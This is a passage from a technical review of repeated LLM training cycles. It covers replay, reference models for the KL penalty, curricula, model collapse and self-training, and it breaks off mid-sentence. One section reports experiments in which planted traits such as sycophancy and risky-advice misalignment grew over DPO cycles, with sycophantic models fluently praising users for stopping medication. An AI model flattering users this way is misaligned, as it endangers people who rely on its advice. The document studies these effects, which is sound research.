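Full replay lowered the score on the newest subject, instruction following, from 36.3 to 35.1. The number of replay steps also grows with the square of the number of stages, because each stage has to cover all the earlier subjects. At seven steps per earlier subject, replay takes 70 steps over five stages but 315 over ten, more than the roughly 210 steps spent on new material.

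These results come from one small model, and Qiu trained most configurations only once. Merging the weights of the five specialists directly, without further training, gave an average of 52.3, higher than any trained schedule. All five specialists descended from the same student, which Qiu notes is the most favourable case for merging. Merging them one at a time averaged 50.4, but the resulting model gave safe answers to only 19.6% of the harmful prompts in one safety test, a failure that a developer choosing by the average alone would have missed.

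An older checkpoint can be a better teacher for some problems than the best checkpoint of a run. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) shows that, in five kinds of agent task, older checkpoints solve many problems that the selected checkpoint fails. Its method uses an old checkpoint as a teacher only on problems where that checkpoint does better, and only on the student's failed attempts. Overall performance rose in all five kinds of task, but the student recovered only part of the lost ability and got worse at some tasks.

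A frozen copy of the student can also be one of the teachers, as in Nemotron 3 Ultra. In its work on Super, NVIDIA calls this copy a self-anchor. The anchor has no effect while the student still matches it, and pulls the student back once the two differ. In the first stage of Super's distillation, NVIDIA sent 5% of the prompts to the anchor. For the second stage, it made a new anchor from the student produced by the first, raised the share to 10%, and stopped using the agent and reasoning teachers. It sent prompts on those teachers' subjects to the new anchor instead, to keep the student close to what it had already learned.

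A renewed anchor can pass on only what the latest model still has. If each stage kept 95% of an old skill, about 60% would remain after ten stages, even though the loss at each stage would look small. Keeping the original snapshot as well gives the developer a fixed standard, but it also preserves any faults the original had, so the developer must decide which prompts to send to it.

### Documents that return in a fixed order

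In all these methods, the developer has to act to bring an old skill back. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) found a case in which a model partly recovers just before the old material returns.

Researchers trained a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters on 100 news articles that were not in its pretraining data. They trained it for ten steps on each article in turn, and repeated the whole sequence in the same order for a total of five passes. After each article, they measured the model's loss on all 100.

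During the second round, the loss on the first article rose as expected while the model trained on the others. It peaked at about the sixtieth article and then began to fall. By the time the model returned to the first article, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten in that round. When the researchers shuffled the order each round, the loss kept rising until the model saw the article again.

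The recovery score is the share of the rise in loss on an article that is reversed before the article's next turn. If the loss is 1.0 just after training, climbs to 2.0 and is back at 1.4 just before the next turn, the score is 60%. The effect was slight at 160 million parameters, much clearer at 410 million, and generally stronger in larger models, up to the largest tested, at 2.8 billion. Models with random starting weights also showed it, but more weakly. It still appeared in sequences of 200 articles. Longer passages and small random changes to the articles between rounds weakened it.

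The table gives the average loss (lower is better) on each article just before the model trained on it again, from the second round onwards.

| Parameters | Fixed order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| 1 billion | 1.03 | 1.51 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.14 | 1.51 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.34 | 1.79 |

This comparison favours the fixed order because it tests the model only on the article that comes next. It doesn't show that the finished model is better overall.

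Yang and colleagues found that repeated training gives neighbouring articles similar internal representations, so an update on one also lowers the loss on those around it. Training on an article helps with the one before it nearly as much as the one after, and the recovery does not require the model to predict which article comes next. A simple linear model reproduces the pattern but does not explain why it is stronger in language models than in image models.

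The experiment tested only memory of the particular articles used in training, not instruction following, refusals or values. Training cycles also do not normally repeat identical material, since developers change the data and the reward between them. The later replay studies do not show whether whole stages behave like the articles, because neither Qiu nor Atreya and colleagues ran their stages repeatedly in a fixed order. A developer has no good reason to expect lost safety behaviour to return by itself just because the stage that trains it is next.

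### More passes over the same text

The aim of repeating human-written text is to learn more from it, not to recover a lost skill. The rule of thumb of about four epochs for a single model comes from work in 2023.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, use passes beyond that number to build a group of models instead. Their "hyper-epoch" pretraining trains a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of web text in cycles of two epochs. Each cycle starts with a high learning rate, which moves the model away from its previous solution, and ends with a low one, which lets it settle before the researchers save a snapshot. After a warm-up period, each new snapshot learns partly from the text and partly from the previous snapshot's predicted probabilities. The final output is a weighted average of the snapshots' predictions.

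This group reached a loss of 3.003 with 256 epochs in total. Eight models trained separately for 32 epochs each reached 3.048 when averaged. The difference is about 4% in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, where lower is better. The new method needed only about 56 epochs to match the eight models. Training for 960 epochs lowered the loss by a further 0.016. Average accuracy on three question-answering tests rose from 64.4% to 65.7% at 256 epochs and 66.0% at 960, with a standard error of about one point on each test.

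The gain comes from combining snapshots of the model. The best result at 256 epochs combined 128 snapshots, so each prediction took 128 runs of the model, although combining 16 did nearly as well. The amount of training text was also tiny compared with what released models use. The results support making many passes when text is very scarce and the developer has enough compute to run several models, but they do not overturn the older finding about a single model.

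### Order and difficulty

Curriculum learning arranges training data from easy to hard. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (Shebzukhov, 2026), a student project at Stanford, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to translate mathematical statements into Lean4, a language for computer-checked proofs. It compared a staged curriculum, which took 74,700 examples in order of difficulty across ten levels, with one pass over the same examples in random order.

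Shebzukhov then had a second model translate the Lean4 back into English and scored how close the result was to the original statement. On unused examples from the same collection, the staged run scored 0.513 and the shuffled run 0.519 (p = 0.46). On a separate set of competition problems, they scored 0.422 and 0.432 (p = 0.32). Neither difference was statistically significant. The staged run also had a slightly higher prediction error, 0.680 compared with 0.640. However, the runs differed in more than order, because the staged run re-warmed the learning rate at every level, while the shuffled run warmed up only once.

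Evidence from pretraining is more favourable to ordering the data. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) describes three ordered runs whose performance peaked early. The researchers took the data each run had used up to its best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained again. The ordered runs did better than the shuffled ones, but setting the cut-off at each ordered run's best checkpoint gave that run an advantage.

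Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, presented in three easy-to-hard orders and one random order. All the models went through the same phases of learning, and the order mainly changed how long each phase lasted. Reversing one of the easy-to-hard orders removed much of its accuracy advantage. The order affected training stability less in the larger models.

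Qiu reports one result in which training on subjects in separate blocks beat mixing them. In a study of a model with 7 billion parameters, the best of the subject orders tried scored 65.8, compared with 64.4 when every batch contained all the subjects. The method also prevented weight changes that would interfere with earlier subjects. The run visited each subject only once, so it is not evidence that returning to earlier subjects helps.

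The closest example of returning to the same tasks "at a deeper level" comes from games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against copies of themselves. The rules stayed the same, but the opponent grew stronger as the model improved. Self-play for 400 training steps raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning tests from 34.0 to 44.5. Fine-tuning on 25,000 expert games raised it only to 39.7, and training against fixed opponents also did worse. Liu and colleagues did not compare self-play with a shuffled mixture of weak and strong opponents, so the variety of opponents may matter more than the rising difficulty.

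None of these experiments shows that returning to the same skills at a deeper level beats mixing everything together. To test this, a developer would need two runs with the same tasks, total compute and learning-rate schedule. One would cycle through all the subjects several times, with harder tasks each time, and the other would present the same tasks in random order. Qiu's mixed run is the nearest available control. It matched the best revisiting schedule in 70 fewer steps, but the tasks in that schedule did not get harder with each visit.

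## Where each cycle starts: the latest checkpoint or the original model

A developer who repeats a training stage must choose whether to start each cycle from the latest weights (continual training) or the original ones (reinitialised training). The developer must also choose a reference model for the KL penalty. DPO normally uses the same checkpoint for both the starting point and the reference, but they can differ. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that Mistral 7B performed better when trained with a stronger model as the reference than with its own starting checkpoint.

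### How small steps add up

The effect of a moving reference follows from the formula for the optimal model under a KL penalty:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose that the reward stays the same and that the developer makes each new model the reference for the next cycle. The first cycle gives π₀ · exp(r/β), the second multiplies this by exp(r/β) again, and after k cycles

π_k ∝ π₀ · exp( k · r / β )

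If the original model remains the reference, every cycle has the same optimum, the one for k = 1. Six cycles that each use the latest checkpoint as the reference have the same optimum as one cycle with β divided by six.

For example, a model might be equally likely to give either of two answers, with a reward that doubles the odds of the first answer in each cycle. The reward does this if r/β is log 2, or about 0.69, higher for the first answer than for the second.

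| Cycles | First answer, moving reference | First answer, fixed reference | KL from previous model (moving) | KL from original (moving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 66.7% | 0.044 | 0.193 |
| 3 | 88.9% | 66.7% | 0.028 | 0.344 |
| 6 | 98.5% | 66.7% | 0.005 | 0.614 |

A developer who looked only at the KL divergence within each cycle would see it shrink and might conclude that the model was stabilizing. Adding up the six values wouldn't help much, because their sum is 0.16, about a quarter of the model's actual divergence from the original.

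The reward usually changes between cycles. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) shows that the final model then approximates π₀ · exp( (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)/β ). Errors that differ between rewards partly cancel in this sum, but an error that all the rewards share, such as a higher score for flattery, adds up in full. Similarly, *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that once noisy preferences have distorted a model, using it as the next reference carries the distortion into the next objective.

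The derivation assumes that every cycle reaches its exact optimum, that β never changes, and that the reward is defined for every possible response, including ones unlike any the reward model has seen. The growth has a limit, because repeated cycles concentrate probability on the highest-scoring responses, so if people like mild flattery best, the model ends up mildly flattering.

If each cycle reached an exact optimum, the result would depend on the reference model but not on the starting weights. Real cycles stop after a limited number of updates, so the model ends up fairly close to where it started, and the starting weights matter too.

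### Planting a trait and training on the results

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether traits grow in practice. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They planted a trait in a model by training it on a small seed dataset, then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. They used seven traits:

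- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- misalignment, here in the form of risky advice
- hopelessness
- lucky, a superstitious optimism
- sycophancy
- pessimism about NVIDIA's shares
- misanthropy

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each model's answers to twelve questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counts as amplification if the score at any cycle from the fourth onwards is at least 15 points above the seeded model's score. This rule counts a single high score from those cycles but excludes a steady rise of ten points. A trait that starts above 85 cannot qualify because the scale stops at 100.

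In the first two settings, the model learned by imitation, through either SFT on chat answers or training on free-form documents that stood in for web text. Each cycle started from the original model, so only the generated text carried over.

Amplification in the chat setting depended on tiny details. The lucky trait grew when Roe and colleagues used 24 seed examples and generated 30 or 40 new ones per cycle. With 26 seed examples, it had almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. More data made traits last but did not make them grow. The bliss trait stayed roughly steady with 250 or 1,000 new examples per cycle, and in longer runs it persisted for at least 20 cycles.

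The document setting covered three traits and four models. Of 270 trials, 12 showed amplification: five for bliss, five for the NVIDIA trait and two for misalignment. In a 32-billion-parameter model, bliss and misalignment both grew with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50. Some of these cases still showed amplification when the batch size or learning rate was changed, which makes them slightly more robust than the chat cases.

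Roe and colleagues then reran chat settings that had produced amplification, using new random seeds. Some reruns kept the original seeded model, and others retrained it.

| Trait | Amplified again, same seeded model | Amplified again, seeded model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
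| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The one-in-170 figure may make amplification look more fragile than it is. The seed datasets were only just large enough to plant the trait. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples took the seeded model from the 5% threshold to the 40% threshold, so a retrained model often had no trait to amplify. The first column is more relevant to a developer whose model already has a trait. However, most of its successes come from hopelessness, and its rates don't apply to a setting picked at random, because Roe and colleagues reran only settings where amplification had already occurred.

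Amplified traits often ruined the model. The lucky model wrote little except emojis, and a hopeless one kept writing that it was sorry. Roe and colleagues call this a natural deterrent, since nobody would release such a model. But a developer shouldn't count on it, because the models in the team's sycophancy runs still wrote fluently while praising users for plans such as stopping their medication.

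### When the newest answer always wins

The third setting used DPO to train one 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on four of the traits. The first cycle had 100 pairs, in which an example of the trait was preferred to the original model's answer. Each later cycle had between 40 and 160 pairs, with the preferred answer from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. This imitates users who consistently prefer the newer model.

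With continual training, traits grew reliably, except for misalignment, which hardly moved. Bliss grew strongly and misanthropy moderately. The lucky trait grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per cycle. In three of those runs, which combined a weak penalty with a lot of data, the answers became much less coherent. The judge still rated the answers in the others as coherent, but measuring sentence length could reveal a change. In an example that Roe and colleagues examined, sentences were much shorter by the fourth cycle.

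Early scores stayed very close to the original model's, so someone who evaluated the model after one or two cycles could have missed the start of a steep rise.

When each cycle started from the original model instead, the growth nearly disappeared. The exception was training with a constant learning rate and a large dataset of 600 pairs per cycle. Even then, the scores stopped rising after the second cycle, whereas in continual training they rose until they reached the top of the scale.

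Carrying over the weights was not enough by itself to produce reliable growth. Continual training on documents produced no clear amplification, and continual SFT on hopeless answers gave much the same mixture of growth and collapse as the reinitialised version. Reliable growth came from combining continual training with preferences that always pushed in one direction.

### How far the DPO result reaches

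The lucky trait still grew when Roe and colleagues took the rejected answers from the model two cycles back instead of from the original. The exaggerated contrast that comes from comparing every new model with the original therefore can't be the only cause. In both versions, however, a rule decided that the newer answer was better, so the experiment shows what constant pressure does to a model, but not how often real users or graders apply it.

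A second difficulty is that the starting weights and the reference model always moved together.

| Starting weights | Reference model | Result in Roe and colleagues' DPO runs |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | Latest | Traits grew reliably |
| Original | Original | Almost no growth |
| Latest | Original | Not tested |
| Original | Latest | Not tested |

A developer would probably most like to know what happens when each cycle starts from the latest weights but uses the original model as the reference. This keeps the skills the model has learned while penalising its total distance from the original. Without testing this setup, we cannot tell whether resetting the weights or fixing the reference stopped the growth.

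The amount of training may matter more than either. If the preferred answers come from a distribution p and the rejected ones from q, the exact solution to the DPO objective is π_ref · (p/q)^(1/β), rescaled to sum to one. In the main experiment, p was the latest model and q the original. Let L(k) be the logarithm of how much the odds of a trait-laden answer over a plain one have grown since the original model. The exact solutions then give

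- continual training: L(k+1) = (1 + 1/β) · L(k)
- reinitialised training: L(k+1) = (1/β) · L(k)

The trait did not compound in the reinitialised runs, although in theory it should have. Even the strongest penalty tested, β = 0.4, gives growth factors of 3.5 and 2.5. Both are above 1, so the trait should compound even when the weights and the reference are reset, because the preferred answers reintroduce it.

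The likely reason is that each cycle stopped well short of its optimum. Most cycles made one pass over at most 160 pairs at a low learning rate, which leaves a freshly reset model close to the original. The one exception, which had more data and a learning rate that did not fall, fits this explanation, though the formula doesn't account for its early plateau. If this explanation is right, a reset probably won't give the same protection when a developer trains on tens of thousands of pairs per cycle.

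The measurements are also coarse. Roe and colleagues had more than 1,000 models to evaluate, so they used one small model to judge both the traits and the coherence of the answers. Twelve single-turn questions cover few of the ways a trait might appear. The questions for the NVIDIA trait measured general caution, because pessimism about one company's shares seemed too narrow to survive many cycles. Comparisons between the runs are more reliable than the exact scores.

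### Biases that the model already had

All seven traits came from outside the model. Separate research gives more reason to worry about tendencies that the original model already has.

It borrows from research on how languages and customs change as people learn them from one another. In iterated learning, each learner studies the output of the previous one and then produces examples for the next. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply this to language models. They treat each model as a Bayesian learner with a prior P₀(h), its initial belief in each hypothesis h about how to respond. One hypothesis might be that good answers are long. After seeing data d, the learner updates its belief:

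P(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) · P₀(h)

It then picks the most probable hypothesis and generates data from it. Ren and colleagues argue that over enough generations the chain settles on a peak of the prior, so a slight initial preference can take over completely. Selection can steer this process: if graders or tests rule out some hypotheses, the chain settles on a peak among those that remain.

The argument assumes that learners always pick the most probable hypothesis. If they instead choose hypotheses at random in proportion to their probability, the chain works like a Gibbs sampler, a statistical procedure that *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes. The chain ends by reproducing the prior, and in Chazelle and Wang's version learners are eventually taught nothing they did not already know. With a prior of 60% to 40%, such learners stay at 60% to 40% in the long run,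 whereas learners who always pick the most probable hypothesis can end at 100% to 0%.

The same mathematics explains why a planted trait can fade. Suppose the prior gives a trait a 10% chance, someone plants it in the first model, and each new model learns from a single answer by the previous one. That answer shows the trait 90% of the time if the previous model has it and 10% of the time otherwise. The chance that a model has the trait then falls from 100% to 45%, 24%, 15% and 12% over four generations, approaching the prior's 10%.

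More data per generation slows the return to the prior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), which tests iterated learning through fine-tuning, argues that passing on as many as 50,000 passages slows the growth of a bias but doesn't stop it. So the steady bliss scores in Roe and colleagues' larger runs may reflect a very slow change rather than none.

Ren and colleagues first tested their theory without changing any weights. They asked models to invent acronyms, using the previous round's answers as examples in the prompt. The models were biased towards acronyms that were common words, and the share of these acronyms rose from 20% (four of 20) to 93.5%. When a filter let through only uncommon acronyms, the share ended at 25%, although results varied widely between runs.

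In their test on actual training, which concerned response length, they trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on its own responses. In each round, another language model ranked several responses by helpfulness, and the best and worst became the preferred and rejected answers. As training went on, responses grew much longer than those of models trained with SFT or ordinary RLHF, and the model's win rate also rose. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth and kept most of the helpfulness, but a stronger instruction damaged helpfulness.

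This test gives the theory only limited support. The proof assumes that every generation starts from the same prior, but here the weights carried over from round to round, and Ren and colleagues did not run a version that reset them. The ranking model may also have ranked long answers higher, in which case the growth in length came from the ranking rather than from the trained model's own prior. The success of the instruction to be concise fits either explanation.

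The two studies agree about continual preference training, where length grew in one and several planted traits grew in the other. For imitation from a fresh start, Ren and colleagues call amplification inevitable, while Roe and colleagues found it rare. The theory can explain this apparent disagreement. It predicts that the trait with the highest prior probability wins, and a trait planted from outside usually isn't that one, so it should fade. The hopelessness runs are harder to explain with this theory, because models with an original score below 5 sometimes reached 83 or more.

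Imitation can strengthen some biases. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own political writing and found a growing right-leaning bias. The bias grew even when they limited model collapse, the general loss of quality from such training. This conflicts with Roe and colleagues' suggestion that collapse partly protects against amplification. Developers therefore have reason to track the original model's leanings, such as wordiness or a political slant, as well as the traits they fear someone might introduce.

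### The price of starting again

Reinitialising discards everything that earlier cycles put into the weights. The next cycle has to teach all of this again from data, and any skill without enough examples in the data is lost. Microsoft's restarts of MAI-Thinking-1 showed that this can be practical, but they relied on the earlier model's responses, which can also bring back old habits and so make the restart less thorough.

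Holding the reference fixed also has a drawback. In the example with two answers, the first might be better, and a fixed reference would still leave the worse answer at 33%. The developer could raise the first answer to 98.5% by dividing β by six and keeping the original model as the reference. That loosens the constraint in one visible decision, whereas a moving reference loosens it over six cycles that each look modest.

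A distant reference can make training harder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the penalty grows as the model improves and can eventually prevent further improvement. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one method, M-DPO, worked better with a moving reference than with a fixed one.

The study of visual hallucinations trained an image-description model on easy, then medium, then hard examples, and directly measured the effect of updating the reference between stages. Updating it modestly reduced the share of descriptions containing invented objects, from 9.67% to 7.00% (from 29 to 21 descriptions, if each of the 300 test cases counts once). When the examples were not sorted by difficulty, updating the reference made no difference to this measure. Three stages are too few to show how unwanted traits would develop over a long schedule.

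Some methods move the reference more gradually. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes two of them. One mixes a little of the current model into the reference at every step, and the other replaces the reference after a set number of steps. Both can slow the movement without limiting how far the model eventually goes.

In the idealised case, a periodic reset sets a limit. If a developer moved the reference for three cycles and then returned both it and the weights to the original, the favoured answer in the earlier example would never exceed 89%, provided the reward did not change. Blending old and new weights, which Wolf and colleagues consider as an option for iterated RLHF, is a partial reset.

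Roe and colleagues recommend limiting the number of DPO cycles that build on one another. They also suggest alternating DPO with SFT on a fixed, curated dataset, because a penalty calculated token by token may miss a slow change in overall behaviour. They tested a reset after every cycle but not after every few, so a developer can't tell from their results how many cycles can safely run between resets.

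## Training on the model's own outputs

Text that an earlier model wrote can carry its habits into a new training cycle, even if the developer resets the weights. Repeated training on such text can also cause model collapse, a loss of accuracy and variety. Whether and how quickly collapse happens depends mostly on what the developer does with the older data and how they select the new text.

### How repeated sampling loses variety

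Even a model with two parameters can collapse. Suppose we draw 100 values from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1. We fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those values most probable. We then draw 100 new values from the fitted curve, discard the old ones and fit again.

The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. Values lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so with n values the estimate averages (n − 1)/n of the true variance. With 100 values, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a generation:

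E[ variance after k generations ] = 0.99^k

That leaves about 90% after ten generations, 61% after fifty and 13% after 200.

Most runs end below this average, because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor and a few runs with high variance raise the average. After fifty generations, half of all runs have a variance below about 36% of its starting value, while about one run in six is still above its starting value. Correcting the estimate for the 1% bias keeps the average at its starting value, but the variance of a typical run still shrinks. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that even then the variance goes to zero with probability 1. The mean also drifts at random, and after fifty generations it is typically about 0.6 of an original standard deviation from its starting point.

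*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size. With a million values instead of 100, the expected variance would fall by only 0.005% over fifty generations.

Rare cases can disappear long before the overall variance has fallen much. Suppose that a simple model learns how often each word occurs in a text, writes a new text of about the same length, and passes it to the next model. A word that occurred once has a 37% chance of being absent from the new text. The next model then gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. According to Suresh and colleagues, a word that occurred λ times in the original survives k generations with probability

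1 − exp( −λ · g_k ), where g₁ = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − exp( −g_k )

| Occurrences in the original text | Survives 1 generation | Survives 10 | Survives 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 4% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 32% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

The formula is exact if the length of each text varies slightly at random, and a lower bound if the length is fixed. Real language models forget less abruptly, because they give every token some probability and can generalize to a rare word from similar ones. But they also have sources of error that this simple model leaves out, such as imperfect training.

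### Replacing the old data or adding to it

The experiment that made model collapse widely known used OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on that text from 115 to 34. They then had the model write the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block of the training text, and trained the next model on the resulting artificial dataset, which was as large as the original.

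Later models trained without any of the original data still learned part of the task but did worse on real text. Given a passage about church towers, one ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

Generating the text with beam search probably sped up the loss of rare wording. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations, so much of that wording was gone before the next model started training.

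Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, challenged the assumption that new data replace old data. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new set of the same size. The next model started from random weights and trained either on the new set alone or on the original stories plus every set generated so far.

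Replacing the data raised the test error at every model size, while accumulating it left the error the same or lower. The error under replacement rose faster when the models sampled at a lower temperature, which favours probable tokens. Accumulation also gives later models more text, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained models on equally large datasets made only of new synthetic stories. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so quantity alone doesn't explain the benefit. Accumulation was less successful with a model that generates images of faces, whose error still rose slowly and which stopped producing details such as glasses.

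They also derived the difference exactly for linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Each generation fits the weights, then relabels the same inputs with its own predictions plus fresh random noise. If c is the error of the first model, the error of the nth is

- replacing: c · n
- accumulating: c · ( 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² ), which stays below c · π²/6, or about 1.64c

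When data accumulate, the nth batch is only 1/n of the total, so its noise moves the weights 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much squared error. If the dataset grows but contains only the latest model's output (middle column below), the error grows slowly but without limit.

| Generation | Replacing, same size | Replacing, growing size | Accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
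| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 50 | 50 | 4.50 | 1.63 |

The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, that there are more examples than weights, and that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. It also assumes that every generation adds the same number of examples, that the noise is independent, averages zero and stays the same size across generations, and that nobody selects which outputs to keep.

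The assumption about the average matters most for unwanted behaviour. Suppose that every model also biases its labels by the same amount in the same direction. By the same algebra, the total bias at generation ten is nine times a single model's bias if new data replaces the old, and about 1.9 times if new data is added to the old. The second figure is much smaller, but it grows without limit over further generations. Keeping old data therefore protects less well against a shared bias, the kind that could amplify a trait, than against random errors.

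Researchers still disagree about whether accumulation solves the problem, partly because they define collapse differently. *Position* (2025) quotes a stricter view, that collapse "generally persists even when mixing real and synthetic data" unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This view counts a model as collapsed if it is clearly worse than one trained on real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term only if the error keeps growing. A regression model with 1.55 times the original error meets the first definition but not the second.

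It's also unclear how much human data is enough to prevent collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed shares of real data do not stop it, and leaves open how much is needed. The good result with 10% of the original data came from one small model over a few generations, so it is a weak basis for choosing a percentage.

### A sampling fault that looks like collapse

Theory predicts that variety fades gradually when datasets are large, but in some experiments models repeated the same phrases within a few generations. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one such rapid loss to the software that generates the text.

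vLLM, a program for running language models, chooses each token by drawing a random number for every possible token and picking the one with the highest ratio of probability to random number. A seed is a starting value that makes these draws repeatable. If a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, every request gets the same random numbers at the same position, so the tokens given low numbers turn up in unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes these tokens more probable. If the developer keeps the same seed for the next round of generation, vLLM picks the same tokens again, with ratios even further above the others.

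Liu and Han separated the two conditions. In each generation, they trained a fresh copy of the base model on 2,100 texts generated by the previous model. The table shows the share of four-word sequences that were unique after three generations. This share was at least 0.98 at the start.

| All requests share the draws | Draws repeat every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
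| Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Five other models also lost variety quickly under the repeated shared seed and kept it with separate seeds. Using a separate seed for each request therefore prevents the problem with almost no extra effort. Changing the seeds after the damage is done is less effective. In the damaged StableLM-2-1.6B, one phrase filled every sample, and it still opened 46% of them with separate seeds.

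This fault cannot explain all reports of collapse. It did not appear when the models sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and it cannot affect ordinary beam search, which the OPT-125M experiment used, because beam search makes no random draws. However, Liu and Han found signs of it in data released with a peer-reviewed study of Gemma-2-27B, so some published results may combine the effects of the fault with those of real collapse. Three of the eight models they tested also became incoherent without the repeated seed. Nearly all the word sequences those models produced were still unique, so a developer who tracks only repetition would miss the problem.

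### Removing noise and forgetting signal

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, explain why a few rounds of training on a model's own outputs can help before further rounds do damage. Their model is also a linear regression, but it has more weights than examples. The first fit uses noisy labels. In each later round, the previous model labels fresh inputs without adding noise, and a new model learns from those labels.

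Because there are too few examples to determine all the weights, each new model keeps only part of what its teacher learned. The lost part contains noise from the original labels as well as real signal. In the simplest version, the signal lies along one direction in which the inputs vary s times as much as in any other. If there are (1 + τ) times as many weights as examples, then each round multiplies

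- the learned signal by s/(s + τ)
- the inherited noise error by 1/(1 + τ)

Resampling the inputs also adds a small error every round. The table applies their formulas to a case with twice as many weights as examples (τ = 1), s = 25 and a true weight of 1 along the strong direction. The noise in the original labels has a variance of 4, except in the last column, where it is 0.2. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of 25.

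| Rounds of self-training | Error from forgotten signal | Error from noise | Total | Total with cleaner labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 | 3.11 |

Three rounds work best when the labels are noisy, but even the first round makes the model worse when they are clean. The best number of rounds therefore depends on how much noise there is to remove, and a developer who starts with carefully checked data may do best with none.

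How much of a signal survives also depends on its strength. Here the strong signal keeps 96% of its size each round, while anything in the weaker directions keeps half. A skill with little support in the data could therefore fade while the average score is still improving.

Wu and colleagues propose a way to estimate the best stopping point from the data, and test their theory on simulated data. Unlike the model in their setting, a language model usually samples its outputs, which adds new noise every round. The regression with accumulating data includes such noise but has enough examples to determine every weight, so forgetting doesn't occur. Real training probably involves both noise and forgetting. A developer can't calculate the right number of rounds from either theory, but can test the model from each round on held-out tasks with independently checked answers and keep the best one.

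### Dividing the text among several models

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) tested whether models that differ from one another can slow the decline. They divided about 800,000 tokens of WikiText-2 equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, and fine-tuned each copy on its own share. The copies then generated text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again for the next round. They ran ten rounds with OPT-125M and ten with GPT-2.

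The single model did best at first because it saw all the data, but its perplexity on real text rose quickly as the rounds continued. Averaged over all ten rounds, the group of four did best for both kinds of model. The sixteen models started badly, with only about 50,000 tokens each, but improved over time. When Hodel and West extended the OPT-125M runs to twenty rounds, the number of models that gave the best results kept rising. With larger models of 350 million parameters, the single-model collapse was stronger and variety helped more.

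Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text also helped, though less than using several models. In the main experiment, the models generated text with beam search, which already limits the variety of a single model's output.

The measure is the average perplexity of the separate models, so the result doesn't show that this method would give a developer a better single model to release. All the copies also started from the same weights and differed only in their data, so they may have shared biases that pooling could not correct.

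### Choosing which outputs to keep

A developer can also discard bad outputs before they become training data. If a model writes answer y to prompt x with probability p(y | x), and a check accepts that answer with probability r(x, y), the next model learns from a distribution proportional to

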